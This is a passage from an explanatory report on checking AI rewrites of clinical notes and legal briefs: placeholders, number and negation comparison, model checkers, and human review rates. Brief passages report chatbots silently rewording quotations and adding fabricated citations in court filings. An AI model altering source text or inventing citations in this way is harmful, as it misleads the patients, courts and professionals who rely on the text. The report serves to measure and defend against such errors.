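The main weakness is the number of marks. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) measures reviewing effort in clicks, one for each inserted or replaced block of words, so many scattered edits, which polishing tends to produce, count as more effort than a few long ones. The measure also leaves out deletions, which would be a mistake in a clinic, because deleting a "not" can reverse a finding.

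Highlighting changes is therefore most useful when the request limits what the model may edit. At the rates in Chen and Chen's experiment, a 600-word letter would have roughly 18 changed words after Qwen's grammar-only edit, or 380 after Llama's professional rewrite. A doctor can check 18 changes one by one, but with 380 they would have to read both letters in full.

### Placeholders and automatic comparison: a worked example

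Placeholders keep important details away from the model. Software replaces each one with a code, the model rewrites the text around the codes, and the software then puts the originals back. Take this invented note, which mentions two blood-pressure drugs:

"Possible stroke in 2019. Continue ramipril 5 mg daily. Stop amlodipine 10 mg daily. No chest pain."

The model receives:

"Possible stroke in DATE-1. Continue DRUG-1. Stop DRUG-2. No chest pain."

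The model can't change 5 mg to 50 mg, because the text it receives has a placeholder instead of the dose. Each placeholder stands for both a drug and its dose, so the model also can't give one drug another's dose. Before restoring the details, the software checks that every placeholder appears exactly once in the rewritten text.

Automatic comparison works on the finished rewrite, with or without placeholders. The simplest version extracts the set of numbers N from each text and looks for differences:

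$$\text{missing} = N_{\text{source}} \setminus N_{\text{rewrite}}, \qquad \text{added} = N_{\text{rewrite}} \setminus N_{\text{source}}$$

The source contains the numbers 2019, 5 and 10. If a model working without placeholders writes "ramipril 50 mg", the comparison shows that 5 is missing and 50 is new. The software can count words such as "no" and "not" in the same way. The next table shows how both methods handle other errors.

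| Error in the rewrite | Placeholder check | Comparison of numbers and negations |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction to continue ramipril is gone | Catches it: DRUG-1 is missing | Catches it: 5 is missing |
| "The patient has chest pain" | Misses it | Catches it: "no" is missing |
| "Continue amlodipine 10 mg daily. Stop ramipril 5 mg daily." | Misses it: both codes came back | Misses it: the numbers match |
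| "The patient had a stroke in 2019" | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Eat less salt" | Misses it | Misses it |

The third error is the most worrying, because the patient would take the wrong drug and neither check would catch the mistake. Comparing whole claims could catch it, since "continue ramipril" and "stop ramipril" contradict each other, but that requires a program that can interpret sentences.

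A list of hedging words could catch the strengthened claim about the stroke. To build a set of test cases, *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) used rules that find modal verbs such as "may", frequency words and approximate quantities. The researchers then had each proposed edit screened in context to check that it clearly changed what the sentence asserted. A hospital would also need to check edits in context, because a word list alone would wrongly flag a change from "possible stroke" to "may have had a stroke" and miss a change from "was effective" to "is effective".

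Number checks are practical on a very large scale. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested whether the numbers in scientific abstracts reappeared in 91,953 AI rewrites. This check would miss any number that the model had added, and 63.7% of the rewrites were longer than their originals. A hospital should also check that every number in the rewrite appears in the original.

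Most tests of placeholders concern privacy, because the method also hides patients' and clients' names from an outside company. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested two small models, which wrote summaries and reply letters from artificial documents full of placeholders. In 760 English answers, the software restored at least 99% of the placeholders the models used. In Russian, where names change their endings, it restored only 94.6% of the names. The study did not check whether each detail returned to the right place, so it would have counted the swapped drugs in the example as a success.

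The software also has to recognise a detail before it can protect it. The best existing tool left at least one complete personal detail exposed in 58% of the British documents. Beskorovainyi's own software did so in 0.2%, but he had developed it on documents from the same generator. He tested names, addresses and identity numbers. Doses and legal citations would need their own recognition rules and tests.

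Models sometimes rewrite a placeholder, drop it or invent a new one. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that leaves such cases unresolved instead of guessing which detail belongs there. This is the right choice for a dose, because readers are more likely to notice a missing dose than a plausible wrong one.

These methods suit legal documents well. If GLG Law had replaced each quotation in its Connecticut briefs with a placeholder, ChatGPT could not have reworded the quotations. In the Oregon trademark case, comparing the citations before and after the edit would have shown the two that Copilot added, though placeholders would not have stopped it from adding them.

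### A second model as checker

A second model can compare meanings, which a word list can't, but it is much better at judging what a text contains than at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single addition, alteration or omission. Models then judged each note against the consultation transcript.

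The researchers tried eight versions of the usual approach, asking a model for an overall verdict or score. For additions and alterations, the checkers gave the flawed note the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text behind.

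Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note worked better. The researchers could have the model do this in one request or in separate steps.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall yes-or-no verdict, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Overall score, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check facts, one request | 36.9% | 6.2% |
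| List and check facts, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |

If 100 of a hospital's 1,000 notes had such an omission, the one-request method would find about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 56 of the other 900 notes. The method with separate steps would find about 25 and wrongly flag about 24. It also identifies the missing fact and its seriousness, but it cost about $0.45 per note, versus $0.05 for the single request. Both methods would miss most of the omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

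A rewrite should be easier to check than a note based on a conversation, because the source is a finished text, though models also struggle to find omissions in rewrites. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, which gave models an original and an edited version side by side. The models found insertions well, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Ordinary comparison software would mark every deleted word, so it makes sense to use it to find deletions and a model to judge whether they matter.

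False alarms depend partly on how strict the checker is. *Beyond Literal Summarization* reports that its literal checker raised so many in part because it compared each section of the note only with facts for that section. It could therefore reject a penicillin warning in the treatment plan even though the allergy appeared in the patient's history.

The standard used to judge errors can greatly change the measured error rate. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), models proposed 13,678 possible errors in 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. Only 618 remained after an importance filter and a review by two other models instructed to refute whatever they could. Between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. A hospital comparing products needs to know which standard produced each error rate.

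*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives users more control over this trade-off. A hospital chooses how many missed errors it will tolerate, and the software uses example documents to set the threshold for flagging a sentence. On five kinds of medical and biomedical summaries, the software caught 83% to 95% of hallucinated sentences while flagging 8% to 24% of all summary sentences. Another model supplied the reference answers, but the software also flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences that clinicians had identified.

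Many of the flags were still false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\text{share of sentences with an error} \times \text{share of errors caught}}{\text{share of sentences flagged}}$$

For chest X-ray summaries, the published averages give 0.066 × 0.829 / 0.244, or about 22%. Biomedical articles had the highest figure, about 49%. Omissions were even harder to catch. For the three kinds of long document, the software flagged 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review, so many that a reviewer might as well read the whole source.

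When errors are rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested models as proofreaders of 1,000 existing radiology reports. The simplest version flagged 192 reports for human review. Adding a step to remove false alarms cut this to 88, while the number of flagged reports with genuine errors stayed at roughly 12 to 14. The share of flags that were correct therefore rose from about one in 16 to one in six.

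Legal citation checkers need access to court decisions. In *Noland*, running the brief through other chatbots did not stop the false quotations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and added some false statements of law that models had written. Without search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors. When it could search for decisions and read them, it found 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

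When researchers replaced one or two words in real quotations with synonyms, the kind of error in the Connecticut briefs, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the changes. It found 83.2% of misstatements of what a case decided, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. Newer models would very likely do better overall, though page references may remain a problem because many page numbers are available only in commercial databases.

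Missing data also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two thirds. About half the excerpts from briefs contained an inserted error, so a larger share of the flags would be false in a careful lawyer's brief.

### How well people find errors in fluent text

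Human reviewers can judge whether a change matters, but they miss many errors. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four.

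One of the drafts treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 doctors noticed. The other errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines and a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

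Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. If so, a more accurate model could make its remaining errors harder to catch. The doctors were reviewing new replies, so the miss rate may differ when a reviewer can compare a rewrite with its source text.

A second reviewer would help less than one might hope. If each reviewer misses 65% of errors independently, both will miss

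$$0.65^2 \approx 0.42$$

or 42% of them. In practice, reviewers are likely to overlook the same plausible statements, so the figure would be higher.

Reviewers can miss omissions even when they have the source. In Bedi and colleagues' study, three clinicians looked for important information missing from AI summaries and found 50.4% of the omissions without help. With the software's flags, "coverage" rose to 79.0%, and the average review still took about 11 minutes. But this figure counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians themselves marked 60.3% with the flags, an increase that could be due to chance. An automated check found similar improvements in the edited summaries with and without the flags, so the study doesn't show that the flags led to better final texts.

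Human review can work well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors often produce words that make no sense in context, so they are probably easier to spot than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

No published experiment appears to have varied how long doctors or lawyers had to check AI text. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* notes that heavy workloads and time limits increase the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for evidence against it.

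The bias can be strong, even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were ratings rather than text, and none of the studies in the review directly tested whether fluent text makes the bias worse.

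There also appears to be no experiment measuring how many changed statements lawyers catch. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), in which models wrote judgments for a Polish legal qualifying exam. The judgments first struck the expert jury as legally sound, but every model then scored zero for its use of legal provisions. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some public defenders said misleading summaries and interpretations were harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

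Lawyers can review more reliably by following a fixed procedure. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) advises them to open the original source for every cited case, check quotations and references to the record, and document a supervisor's approval. It describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer said he had checked his papers, although five filings cited at least 23 fabricated cases. A record of each source opened is better evidence of a check than a general assurance.

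User testing shows whether nurses can find and follow an instruction. It cannot replace this kind of review, because nurses may follow a clearly written wrong dose as easily as a correct one.

### When checking takes longer than the rewrite saves

Most figures on review time come from AI-drafted messages and notes. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which at 7% implies a normal response time of just under five minutes. A doctor who spends an extra 20 seconds looking up one dose loses that saving.

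Unused drafts also take time to read. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

Whether a draft is worthwhile depends largely on how much the doctor has to edit it. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the family doctor Tim Burdick says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may spend longer than writing it themselves, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when doctors change less than 30%. These are estimates from experience, and the Dartmouth team has not yet measured how long doctors spend editing.

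*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. If a doctor asks a model to polish a finished note, even a much shorter check could take longer than correcting the typing errors by hand.

Better displays may make checking faster. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text significantly reduced legal experts' editing time. Their prototype links facts in a summary to the supporting pages and lines of sworn testimony, and lists facts the summary leaves out. The transcripts they used average about 3,760 lines, so finding a passage by hand is slow. They have not yet reported tests with lawyers.

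The order of the work also affects how long checking takes. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and each takes five minutes to check. A lawyer who checks them all before and after a model polishes the brief spends 400 minutes. If the model polishes the brief first, one full check of 200 minutes is enough. After a late edit, software can confirm in seconds that all 40 citations and their quotations are unchanged. The lawyer then has to review only the sentences around them, where a "may" could have become a "must".
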